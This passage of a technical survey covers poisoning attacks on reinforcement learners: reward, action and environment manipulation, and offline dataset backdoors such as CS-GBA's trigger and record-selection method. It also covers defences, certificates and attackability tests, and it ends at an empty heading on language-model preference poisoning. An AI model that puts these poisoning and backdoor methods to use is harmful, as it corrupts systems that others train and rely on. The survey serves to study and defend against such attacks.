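If M is large enough, the target policy is the best one in the altered environment, so an efficient learner soon takes actions close to the target policy's and receives few penalties. Let δ be the learner's average distance from the best actions and p the chance that the learner fails to learn. The total change over T steps is at most (δ + p) · T · M. With T = 240,000, M = 3 and δ + p = 0.05, this bound is 36,000. An attacker who also rewarded the target actions would make a total change of 720,000.

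An early version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes experiments on two tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the victim was a variant of DQN trained for 240,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, a TD3 learner controlled a running robot for 600,000 steps. Target policies ranged from random to expert. Xu and Singh capped the total change and set M to 3 in MountainCar and 50 in HalfCheetah. Unless the cap was very low, both agents mostly took actions close to the target. The effect outlasted the attack because by then the agents rarely tried the actions whose rewards had returned to normal.

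The attacker doesn't know how large M has to be. In some tests with a small M, the agent behaved almost as if there were no attack. A large M is easier to notice. In standard MountainCar, for example, the reward is −1 at every step, and an altered reward could be −4. Xu and Singh produced their medium and expert target policies by training in the environment, so an attacker who wants such a target needs access to the environment or a policy from someone else.

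This attack is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense because it ignores the learner's internal state, although Xu and Singh call it an "adaptive target attack". They measure success only by the actions the agent takes during training. An agent that never visits a target state can score well on this measure, but Zhang and colleagues would count the attack as unfinished.

| Attack | Knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of the learner | Main difficulty |
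|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Adaptive Attack | Complete | Algorithm and current Q-values | Needs large changes |
| U2 | None at first | That it is a no-regret learner | Needs a great deal of data |
| Sun and colleagues' black-box attack | None at first | Its algorithm | Needs many trial updates |
| Adaptive target attack | None | That it learns efficiently | The necessary penalty is unknown |

### Replacing the agent's actions

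An attacker who can't change the rewards may still be able to change the agent's actions, for example by tampering with a car's brake signal. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai consider an attacker who knows the environment and replaces any action other than the target with the worst available one, so the agent learns to prefer the target.

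The expected number of replacements is at most the learner's regret divided by the smallest gap in any state between the Q-values of the target action and the worst action. With a regret of 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 10,000 replacements. If the target action is the worst one in some state, the attacker has no worse action to substitute there, and the guarantee fails.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to find the worst actions during the attack. Liu and Lai's black-box method, LCB-H, keeps a lower confidence bound on each action's Q-value. Whenever the agent chooses an action other than the target policy's in an episode of H steps, the attacker replaces it with the action that has the lowest bound with probability 1/H, and with the target action otherwise. Most of the episode therefore follows the target policy, which lets the attacker estimate that policy's reward,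 and it needs this estimate to judge the other actions.

Against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning with optimistic exploration, the number of replacements grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Liu and Lai simulated a ring of ten states with five actions for a billion ten-step episodes, and LCB-H needed almost as few replacements as a white-box attacker who used the same probability of 1/H. The general guarantee is much weaker, since for a gap of 0.5 its term for finding the worst actions is about 19 billion replacements, more than the ten billion steps in the simulation. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to continuous actions.

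### Changing the dynamics or another agent

Attacks on an environment's transitions developed similarly. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), Hang Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that makes small changes to the environment to push the agent's policy towards a target. They then applied the trained attacker to agents it had not been trained on. Their *Spiking Pitch Black* (2022) assumes only that the attacker can alter some of the environment's settings, and adds a component that infers what the hidden learner is doing. The evidence for both attacks is experimental. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) combines changes to rewards and transitions and tests the attack in a maze.

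An attacker can also change the learner's environment by controlling another agent in it. Mohammadi and colleagues, in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure such an attack by how far the second agent departs from its usual policy. Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and the learner can take a short aisle or a long one. If the second robot often blocks the short aisle, the learner may come to prefer the long one. The attack fails if waiting for the short aisle to clear is still quicker than taking the long one.

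The second agent affects all the learner's actions in a state at once, so making one action less attractive may also make the target action less attractive. An attacker who changes rewards directly can avoid this by lowering the reward for each competing action separately. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any behaviour of the second agent would work is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that answers this quickly for every environment. An attacker can still search for a good policy by trial and error, and one of the two algorithms Mohammadi and colleagues propose trains a neural network to control the second agent without a model of the environment.

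## Poisoned datasets for offline learning (from 2021)

Unlike an online learner, an offline learner can't try an action again after a false reward. If its dataset holds ten records of an action and five are false, it can't collect more.

Even without an attack, an action with few records can look good by chance, and an offline learner that always picks the highest estimate tends to pick such actions. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic, meaning that they lower an action's estimated value when the data on it are thin, or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This works well against chance errors but less well against an attacker, who can add false records that make a bad action look well supported.

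### The loss that no method can avoid

In 2021, soon after their work on robust policy gradients, Zhang, Chen and colleagues released *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (published 2022). They studied an attacker who can read the whole dataset and replace a share ε of its records. They proved that in a linear MDP with d features and episodes of H steps, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order Hdε, however much data it has.

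The proof considers an attacker who changes records of the state-action pair that appears least often in the dataset. Suppose an environment has 20 state-action pairs (so d is 20), the dataset has 10,000 records, and the attacker can change 1% of them. The rarest pair has at most 500 records. If it has 500 and the attacker makes all 100 changes there, a fifth of its records are false. With rewards of 0 or 1, that can raise the pair's average reward from 0.4 to 0.6.

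Suppose the data average 0.6 for this action and 0.5 for the alternative. The first action is better by 0.1 if the data are clean, but it may be worse by 0.1 if an attacker has changed some records. The dataset looks the same either way, so whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases, or 1 out of a possible 10 over ten steps. A dataset a hundred times larger wouldn't help, because the attacker could then change 10,000 records.

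The attacker only needs to change rewards. With 100 state-action pairs, an attacker who controls 1% of the records can falsify every record of the rarest pair. The factor d makes offline learning unusual. In robust supervised learning, the error need not grow with the number of features, and the best lower bound Zhang and colleagues knew for online reinforcement learning was only of order Hε.

### Coverage and the unknown share

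Zhang and colleagues also designed a learner that comes close to this limit. Like some online learners, it estimates values backwards from the last step of the episode, but it uses a regression method that resists outliers.

How well this works depends on the dataset's coverage, ξ. In an environment with finitely many states, ξ is the share of the dataset that belongs to the rarest state-action pair. The loss due to corruption is at most of order H³ε/ξ when the noise in the rewards is small. If the data are spread evenly, ξ is 1/d and the bound becomes H³dε, which exceeds the unavoidable loss by a factor of H². The learner doesn't have to know ε or ξ.

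In the example, however, H³dε is 200, and the agent can earn at most 10. If we ignore constants, the bound falls below that maximum only when the attacker changes fewer than five of the 10,000 records. The bound shows how the damage grows but guarantees little at realistic poisoning rates.

Few real datasets cover every action. A weaker condition is that the data cover one good policy. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage by κ, which in a finite environment is the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. If the policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, κ is at least 20. The learner penalizes poorly covered actions, and its loss compared with the good policy grows with √(κε). At ε = 0.01, √ε is ten times larger than ε. The learner also has to know ε to set the size of the penalty.

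No method can remove that last requirement. Consider a bandit with two arms and 10,000 stored records, 100 of them from arm 1. All 100 show a reward of 1, while arm 2 averages 0.5. Arm 1 may always give 1, or it may always give 0 and an attacker with a 1% budget changed all 100 rewards. A learner that is guaranteed to do well on clean data must choose arm 1, and in the second case it loses 0.5 per pull on average. The same problem arises with a million records if 10,000 come from arm 1.

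An online learner could settle the matter by pulling each arm another 1,000 times. An attacker limited to 1% of those 2,000 pulls could falsify only 20, moving arm 1's average by at most 0.02. This is why the online policy-gradient method described earlier could do without ε, given a suitable range of starting states, while an offline learner with poor coverage can't.

### Weighting doubtful records

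*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the uncertainty weights used by online learners to stored data and nonlinear models. The attacker acts during data collection, so one false transition can change the rest of the episode. The corruption level C is the error that the attacker introduces into the one-step value calculations, summed over all steps and episodes, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1.

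An online learner can weight each observation as it arrives, using an uncertainty calculated from the earlier ones. Offline, the weights and uncertainties depend on each other, so Ye and colleagues calculate them iteratively. They start with equal weights, calculate how unusual each record is compared with the whole dataset, reduce the weights of the unusual ones, and recalculate. The procedure stops once no weight changes by more than a factor of two, which they prove is accurate enough.

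For a linear MDP and a well-explored dataset of n episodes, the resulting policy's loss is of order

Hd^(3/2)/√n + dC/n.

With ten features, ten steps, a million episodes and C = 1,000, the first term is about 0.32 and the second is 0.01. Ye and colleagues also proved that no method can improve the order of the second term. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data, C grows in proportion to n, so the second term does not shrink as n increases. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result.

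The theory again assumes that the learner knows C, though a standard setting of the weights works for any C up to about √n. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because a total of √n is a share of the data that approaches zero as n grows.

Neural networks can't compute these uncertainties exactly, so the practical version, UWMSG, trains ten networks and gives less weight to records on which their Q-values disagree. Ye and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, with random or adversarial changes to either the rewards or the dynamics (the recorded next states). UWMSG's average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. The gain varied a great deal, and on the two-legged Walker2d with random changes to the dynamics, the scores were 2,279 and 2,123, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

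### Backdoors in stored data

The first attack on a stored batch, by Ma and colleagues in 2019, changed rewards to make the learner adopt a target policy. Later attacks plant backdoors, and *BAFFLE* is the usual benchmark. According to *CS-GBA*, *BAFFLE* poisons 10% of the records, chosen at random. Its trigger sets part of the observed state to median values, and the harmful actions come from a policy trained with a reversed objective.

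The attack in *CS-GBA*, published in January 2026, halves the budget to 5% and chooses each part of the poison more carefully:

1. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean data and finds the records it predicts worst, where the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs most from the estimated Q-value. These records have the strongest pull on a learner, so the attacker poisons the top 5%.
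2. For the trigger, the attacker picks one feature of the state that normally moves together with others, sets it to its 95th percentile and leaves the rest alone. Each value is ordinary, but the combination is rare, as if a medical record listed a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg.
3. The attacker replaces the recorded action with a worse one nearby, found by taking a few small steps in the direction that lowers the Q-value.
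4. The attacker attaches a high reward to this action. The paper's text uses the maximum reward, but its published algorithm uses the 75th percentile.

The third step targets pessimistic learners. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions that are missing from the data, implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating such actions, and BCQ allows only actions that resemble recorded ones. An action close to the recorded one passes all three checks, and the false reward then makes it attractive.

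The table shows the average score on Walker2d. A lower score with the trigger means a more harmful attack.

| Learner | Attack | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | BAFFLE (10%) | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,234 | 2,175 |
| CQL | CS-GBA (5%) | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 1,791 |
| IQL | BAFFLE (10%) | 1,227 | 511 | 896 | 825 |
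| IQL | CS-GBA (5%) | 1,429 | 141 | 877 | 829 |
| BCQ | BAFFLE (10%) | 2,052 | 1,081 | 1,344 | 2,015 |
| BCQ | CS-GBA (5%) | 2,035 | 372 | 1,078 | 1,169 |

The attack's effect depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. CQL lost 87% of its score when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but only 8% when it appeared every 20. The attacker therefore needs frequent control over what the agent observes after training. HalfCheetah, a more stable robot, kept 61% of its score even with a trigger every 10 steps.

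A larger poisoning budget doesn't necessarily make a better backdoor. When the attacker doubled the budget from 5% to 10%, CQL's score on Walker2d without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily, it fell from 1,941 to 937. An owner would probably notice such a drop and discard the policy. *BAFFLE* had the same problem on Hopper, where CQL scored only 951 without the trigger.

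A dataset may also record several agents that will all learn from it, so an attacker has to consider how each agent expects the others to behave. Suppose two warehouse robots each earn 1 if they take the same aisle and 0 if they don't. Both going left and both going right are stable outcomes. An attacker who wants them to go left can change the recorded reward for "both right" from 1 to −0.1 for each robot. Going left is then better for each robot whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how they will coordinate. Young Wu and colleagues developed this kind of reward poisoning in 2023.

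### Certificates by voting

The bounds above compare a learner with the best possible policy, which its owner doesn't know. A certificate addresses the more practical question of whether a given amount of poisoning could have changed what the trained policy does in a given situation. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It measures the amount of poisoning by the number of poisoned trajectories, each of which is the record of one whole episode.

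1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts. The rule looks only at that trajectory, so changing one doesn't move any others.
2. The owner trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, every policy votes for an action, and the action with the most votes wins. A fixed order breaks ties.
4. The owner calculates how many policies would have to change their votes to change the winner.

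Suppose 30 policies vote to brake, 18 to accelerate and 2 to coast, and braking wins ties. If poisoning switches six votes from braking to accelerating, the vote ties at 24 and the car still brakes. If it switches seven, the car accelerates. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part of the dataset, and so at most one vote, which means the certificate covers any six additions or removals. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different parts, so the certificate covers three replacements.

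The owner doesn't need the clean dataset to use the certificate, which covers every dataset within six changes of the one they have. If the clean dataset is among them, training on it would have produced the same action. In that case, the suspected poisoning can't have changed the agent's choice to brake, though braking may still have been wrong.

Votes are often close in the states that matter most, such as the moment before the ball reaches the paddle in Pong, so Wu and colleagues add up the votes from several recent states. In their example, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state, so a single changed vote would alter the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for the first action and 6 for the second. If poisoning makes two policies switch all 14 of their votes from the first action to the second, the first still wins 22 to 20. Adding up votes helped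 in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road and the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. In Breakout and a highway-driving task, the right action changes faster, and voting on the current state alone was often better.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. It explores every action that the poisoned vote could produce in each state along the way, and takes the lowest total. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the game.

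### Certificates from differential privacy

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removed these restrictions using differential privacy, a technique from privacy research. It adds random noise during training so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's data was in the dataset. Because the noise limits how much any one record can influence the result, it also limits the effect of falsifying that record.

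Let η measure how much a given number of false records can alter the outcome of training. Any result is then at most e^η times as likely with the poisoned data as with the clean data, apart from a small allowance δ. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, it follows that

expected reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−η) · (expected clean reward − bδ).

With η = 0.69 and δ close to zero, a policy that would have earned 16 on average still earns at least 8. More false records raise η, and more training noise lowers it.

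Similar reasoning applies to actions. Suppose 90% of the policies trained with this noise would brake and 10% would accelerate. Poisoning can push the first share no lower than 0.9/e^η and the second no higher than 0.1 · e^η, so braking stays ahead as long as η is below about 1.1. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies to estimate these shares, and the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. The certificates are "multi-level" because they cover poisoning of either whole trajectories or single records, and protect either one action or the expected total reward.

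In Freeway, Liu and colleagues certify that the expected reward falls by less than half with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These comparisons exaggerate the progress. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one trajectory, and COPA's percentage must come from a much larger dataset. COPA's certificate also covers one shortened game, while Liu and colleagues' covers the average over full games.

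The certificates for single actions are easier to compare, because Liu and colleagues ran both methods with 50 policies in the same setting. The scores below are from training with DQN on clean data.

| Game | Training | Average score | Poisoned trajectories an action withstands, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Privacy noise, level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
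| Freeway | Privacy noise, level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy noise, level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy noise, level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, the new method withstands almost six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway but only 15% more in Breakout. The largest number it could certify for any action was about five times COPA's. Both defences reduce the score even without an attack, by about a fifth in Freeway and a sixth in Breakout. The highest noise level cut the Breakout score from 389 to 103 with C51, an algorithm that estimates the whole distribution of rewards.

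These certificates cover far fewer changes than a backdoor attacker might make. At noise level 2, an average action in Freeway is certified against changes to about 146 of the 2 million records (0.007%), while an attacker with a 5% budget could change 100,000. Counting changed trajectories instead of records doesn't help, because 100,000 changes spread across all 976 trajectories would alter every one.

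### Robust training without certificates

Other defences aim to learn well from badly damaged data, but offer no guarantee for an individual policy. Several build on implicit Q-learning, which learns its policy by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than average. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to datasets in which any element may be false, calling the result robust implicit Q-learning (RIQL).

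RIQL replaces the usual squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the threshold set at 1, an error of 10 contributes 9.5 instead of 50, so a wildly wrong reward or next state distorts the estimate less. RIQL also trains several Q-functions and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates. A low quantile keeps one inflated estimate from making an action look good.

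*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRACER, which estimates a distribution of possible values for each action. Corrupted records tend to widen this distribution, so TRACER measures its spread by its entropy and gives a record less weight as the entropy rises. During training, groups of 32 corrupted records increasingly showed higher average entropy than groups of 32 clean ones, though distinguishing groups is easier than identifying a single corrupted record.

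The hardest tests corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states together, at a rate of 30%. On the scale used, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Robot | Corruption | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 24.8 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 11.1 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Walker2d | Random | 12.4 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial | 16.6 | 9.2 | 17.2 |
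| Hopper | Random | 25.3 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 19.6 | 24.7 | 24.8 |

TRACER averaged 24.5, compared with 20.3 for RIQL, 18.3 for ordinary IQL and 16.0 for copying the recorded actions. UWMSG, which was designed only for false rewards and dynamics, averaged 7.1. TRACER was the best of the methods tested, but its policies were still poor. It averaged about 60 when only one element was corrupted at a time, so most of the difficulty comes from corrupting the elements together.

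Sequence models instead predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and a desired total reward, much as a language model predicts the next word. They don't compute each value estimate from the next one, so a false reward can't spread through a chain of Q-values. It can still distort the total reward that the model associates with an episode, and the model can still learn to copy a false action.

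### Random errors and deliberate attacks

Random corruption models a faulty sensor fairly well but an attacker much less well, because random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker can push them all in the same direction. In Ye and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, SAC-N, a standard offline learner, scored 7,358 with random changes to rewards and −56 with adversarial ones. The two tests may not have contained the same total corruption, but a defender who had seen only the random test would have concluded that SAC-N needed no protection.

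An attacker can also choose which records to change, and this choice can greatly change the damage done at the same poisoning rate. *CS-GBA* tests this on Walker2d, keeping the trigger, the kind of false action and the 5% budget fixed. With a trigger every ten steps, CQL scored 2,972 when the attacker picked records at random and 452 when the attacker picked those with the largest prediction errors.

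Even the corruption labelled "adversarial" in these benchmarks is a limited test. In the TRACER experiments, the attacker uses value functions trained beforehand to compute changes to states and actions, and reverses the sign of the rewards. It doesn't adapt to the defence, as it could by searching for false records with low entropy. Adversarial corruption sometimes did less harm than random noise. For example, with corrupted observations on Walker2d, CQL scored 61.8 under adversarial corruption and 19.4 under random corruption.

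The RIQL and TRACER comparisons also measure only the policy's performance in a clean environment. A backdoored policy can perform well there, so a defence could score highly in these tests and still leave a backdoor intact.

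## When a poisoning attack cannot succeed cheaply (from 2022)

Some targets are out of reach of a cheap attack, meaning one whose cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if the learner has no defence. The early attacks gave the impression that an attacker could teach a learner anything. In an ordinary bandit, an attacker can promote any arm by lowering the rewards of the others, and Ma and colleagues proved that unrestricted reward changes can make any policy the best one in an MDP with finitely many states. In both cases the attacker can make one action look worse without changing what the learner believes about any other. But many learners generalise from one action to another, and many kinds of reward have a lowest possible value. Either fact can prevent a cheap attack from succeeding.

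### Arms that share features

In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every arm. Suppose three arms have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker wants the learner to pull the third. If the weights are a and b, the expected rewards are a, b and (a + b)/2. The third arm's expected reward is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights makes it strictly the best.

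LinUCB would never pull this target, no matter how much the attacker changes the rewards. Its estimate for the target is the average of its estimates for the other two arms, and its exploration bonus for the target is smaller than the average of their bonuses, so one of those arms always has a higher sum of estimate and bonus. A learner that ignores the features, such as Exp3, lacks this protection because the attacker can lower the other two arms' rewards separately.

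An attacker can still harm the LinUCB learner when the target arm is unreachable. If the true weights are (1, 0), the three arms pay 1, 0 and 0.5, and the third is the target. With little poisoning, an attacker can make the first weight look like −1 so that the learner prefers the second arm, which pays less than the target.

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang and colleagues call an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack with small total changes to the rewards makes the learner pull the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In their example, the true weights are (1, 1), the target has features (0, 1) and reward 1, and a second arm has features (1, 2) and reward 3. As in ordinary bandits, an attacker limited to small total changes has to leave the target's reward alone, which fixes the second weight at 1. The attacker can still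 lower the first weight below −1, which makes the second arm's reward lower than the target's. Adding a third arm with features (−1, 2) blocks the attack, because that arm's reward is lower than the target's only if the first weight is above 1.

An attacker with a large enough budget could still promote the target in the three-arm version. With weights of (0, −1), the target gives a reward of −1 and the other arms each give −2. But the attacker would have to subtract 2 from the target's reward on nearly every pull, for a total of about two million over a million rounds.

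Wang and colleagues' test searches for the change to the reward weights that gives the target arm the largest lead over the other arms without changing the target's own reward. The environment is attackable if and only if this lead is positive. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own separate feature, so some change always puts the target ahead. An attacker who doesn't know the true weights can estimate them in the first rounds, run the test, and then attack LinUCB with total reward changes of order T^(3/4) over T rounds.

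### Rewards with a lowest value

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a different obstacle in MDPs where actions share no features. They require every reward, whether genuine or poisoned, to lie between 0 and 1, and their attacker interferes only when the agent departs from the target policy.

Their example amounts to two rooms and episodes of two steps. At each step, the agent can stay or move to the other room. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first room and 0.6 in the second, and moving gives 1 from either. The attacker wants the agent to always stay. Starting in the first room, this policy gives a total reward of 0.5, while moving and then staying in the second room gives 1.6. The attacker can reduce the reward for moving from 1 to 0, but the agent's second step agrees with the target policy,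 so the agent still gets 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from always staying.

Replacing actions fails too. The attacker can only replace "move" with "stay", which gives the agent the same 0.5 as the target policy, so the target policy never does better. For such targets, the number of actions replaced by the attack in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* may grow in proportion to T.

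The failure of reward changes depends on the rule against altering the target's own rewards. If every episode starts in the first room, an agent that always stays never sees the second, so the attacker could lower the reward for staying in the second room from 0.6 to 0.4 with few alterations. Moving would then earn 0.4, and staying in the first room 0.5. Without the rule, reward changes would be difficult only if some share of episodes started in the second room, because the attacker would then have to alter rewards in all of those episodes.

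An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can impose any target policy whose actions all have positive expected rewards. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, moving then seems to give no reward and leave the agent in the first room, for a total of 0.25. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or the transitions.

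With each departure, the agent loses at least the smallest expected reward of any target action, so its regret limits the number of departures, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attacks on online learners. For standard learners, this limit grows as √T. An attack whose total corruption is below order √T cannot succeed against every learner, because Chen and colleagues' algorithm for resisting strong attackers keeps its regret below order T under that much corruption.

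An attacker who can report arbitrarily low rewards can succeed by changing rewards alone, and the total manipulation needed is again of order √T. In Rangi and colleagues' attack, whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker reports a reward so low that nothing later in the episode could make up for it. In a ten-step episode with average rewards between 0 and 1, the reward for a departure at the first step has to be about −8 or −9. These changes are larger than necessary, but unlike in the U2 attack, the attacker doesn't have to learn the transitions.

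### An exact test for linear MDPs

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends Wang and colleagues' test to linear MDPs. The expected reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, a) · θₕ, where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features and θₕ holds the weights for that step. The transitions are linear in the same features, and so are the Q-values. To find out whether a target policy π† is within reach, an attacker who knows the MDP looks for new reward weights θ†ₕ:

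maximise ε, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π†(s)
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
- ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the Q-value under the new rewards. The Q-value inequality and the reward equality must both hold at every step, in every state the target policy visits.

The inequality makes the target action better than any other by a margin of ε. The equality leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any rewards while the agent follows the target. It also restricts how the attacker can change the rewards of other actions, because their features may overlap with the target's. The limit on the length of θ†ₕ keeps the false rewards within the normal range for a linear MDP. These conditions are linear or convex quadratic in the new weights, so standard software can find the largest possible margin, ε*. The target is attackable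 if and only if ε* is positive. Otherwise the MDP is called intrinsically robust with respect to that target.

For the arms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), ε* is 0. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ε* for Rangi and colleagues' two rooms is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The limit on the length of the weights is looser and would allow a reward of −0.2 for moving, which is low enough for the attack to work. Whether the attack can work therefore depends on which false rewards the learner would accept. If each reward change is capped instead, the program recovers the level above which Zhang and colleagues' attack on Q-learning is certain to work.

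If ε* is positive, the attacker reports rewards based on the new weights whenever the agent departs from the target, and otherwise does nothing. The agent then experiences a fixed MDP in which each departure adds at least ε* to its regret. Since its regret is again below order T, so are the number of departures and the attack cost.

To show that an MDP with a negative ε* is not attackable, it's enough to find one no-regret learner that resists every cheap attack. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which applies LinUCB's approach to linear MDPs. Suppose a cheap attack did make this learner follow the target in almost every episode:

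1. The learner's data on the target's actions would grow in proportion to T, while the total falsification would grow more slowly. Its estimates for those actions would therefore approach the true values.
2. Since the learner keeps choosing the target's actions, it must rate them at least as highly as the alternatives, apart from an error that shrinks over time.
3. The weights behind these ratings would then satisfy the program's conditions with a margin of at least 0, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

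If ε* is exactly 0, the attacker can at best produce a tie, which gives the learner no reason to prefer the target.

The learner in this proof is unusually slow. LSVI-UCB normally applies a penalty of strength 1 to large regression weights, but the proof needs a strength of 4HS√(dt) in episode t, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. With 20 states, ten features and ten steps, this penalty outweighs the data for the first 6.4 million episodes. The learner still has no regret in the long run, but few owners would use it. For any other learner, a negative ε* does not guarantee protection, as Exp3 shows in the three-arm example.

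Robustness also applies only to the exact target policy. An attacker may accept any of several actions in some states. If all the acceptable policies visit the same states, a version of the program finds the easiest combination of actions. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

### Attacking without knowing the environment

An attacker who knows the features and the target policy, but not the rewards or transitions, can attack in two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for a direction in feature space that favours the target action in every relevant state, and reports rewards that push the learner that way. This involves learning only how each action affects the value of the next state along this direction, not the whole environment. The learner soon follows the target policy in most episodes, and the attacker records the true rewards from them.

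In the second stage, the attacker uses this record to estimate how much worse it must make each competing action. It then solves a program like the one above for penalties that do not change the target's rewards. Separately, it changes the target's rewards again to compensate for the false rewards it reported earlier.

If the first stage lasts T₁ episodes, the total cost is of order

HT₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T · T₁) + T/√T₁).

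A longer first stage gives better estimates but leaves more false data to overcome. Setting T₁ to √T balances these two effects and gives a cost of order T^(3/4), the same rate as in linear bandits.

The theorem holds only if the learner is of a particular optimistic type, every action keeps the agent within the states the attacker has checked, the data is varied enough for the estimates to work, and both stages find a sufficient margin. The proof also assumes, but does not derive, a limit on how much the first stage's false data adds to the learner's later regret. With 20 states, ten features and ten steps, the bound's factor in front of T^(3/4) is about 200,000, so the bound falls below the largest possible total change only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. If either stage fails to find a margin, this method doesn't work, but another attack might.

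### Tests on learned representations

Few realistic environments are linear MDPs. To test the theory, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* uses a neural network to learn features that make a simulated task approximately linear. Each training run gives different features, so the same task can be vulnerable with the features from one run and robust with those from another. The experimenters repeated the training, stopping some runs early, until they had 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task. They then ran the white-box attack on every version.

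The attacker wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to head for the wrong hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction, first by the attack's cost and then by the victim's behaviour.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost growth slowed | Predicted vulnerable: victim learned the target behaviour | Predicted robust: cost growth did not slow | Predicted robust: victim did not learn it |
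|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the cases predicted vulnerable and failed in 88–95% of those predicted robust. The test for whether an attacker's total change grows slowly enough is lenient. It fits a straight line to the total early in training and checks whether the later total stays below that line. An attacker whose rate of change fell by a tenth and then stayed level would pass, although the total would still grow in proportion to T. Some attacks may also have failed because the features were poorly trained, in which case the victim might not have learned to run backwards even if the original rewards had favoured it.

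Errors in the features matter most. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, even a little noise in the features often changed the verdict, while noise in the transitions never did. Moderate noise in the reward weights rarely changed it when ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. When ε* was closer to zero, the verdict stayed the same in only 60% of cases at the highest noise level.

The same robot can be vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another, so a negative ε* applies only to the linear representation and doesn't guarantee that the original environment is robust. A deep network keeps adjusting its own features, so it might learn from false rewards that a linear learner could not fit, such as Xu and Singh's penalty on the distance from the target action.

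## Poisoned preferences and checked answers in language-model training (from 2023)

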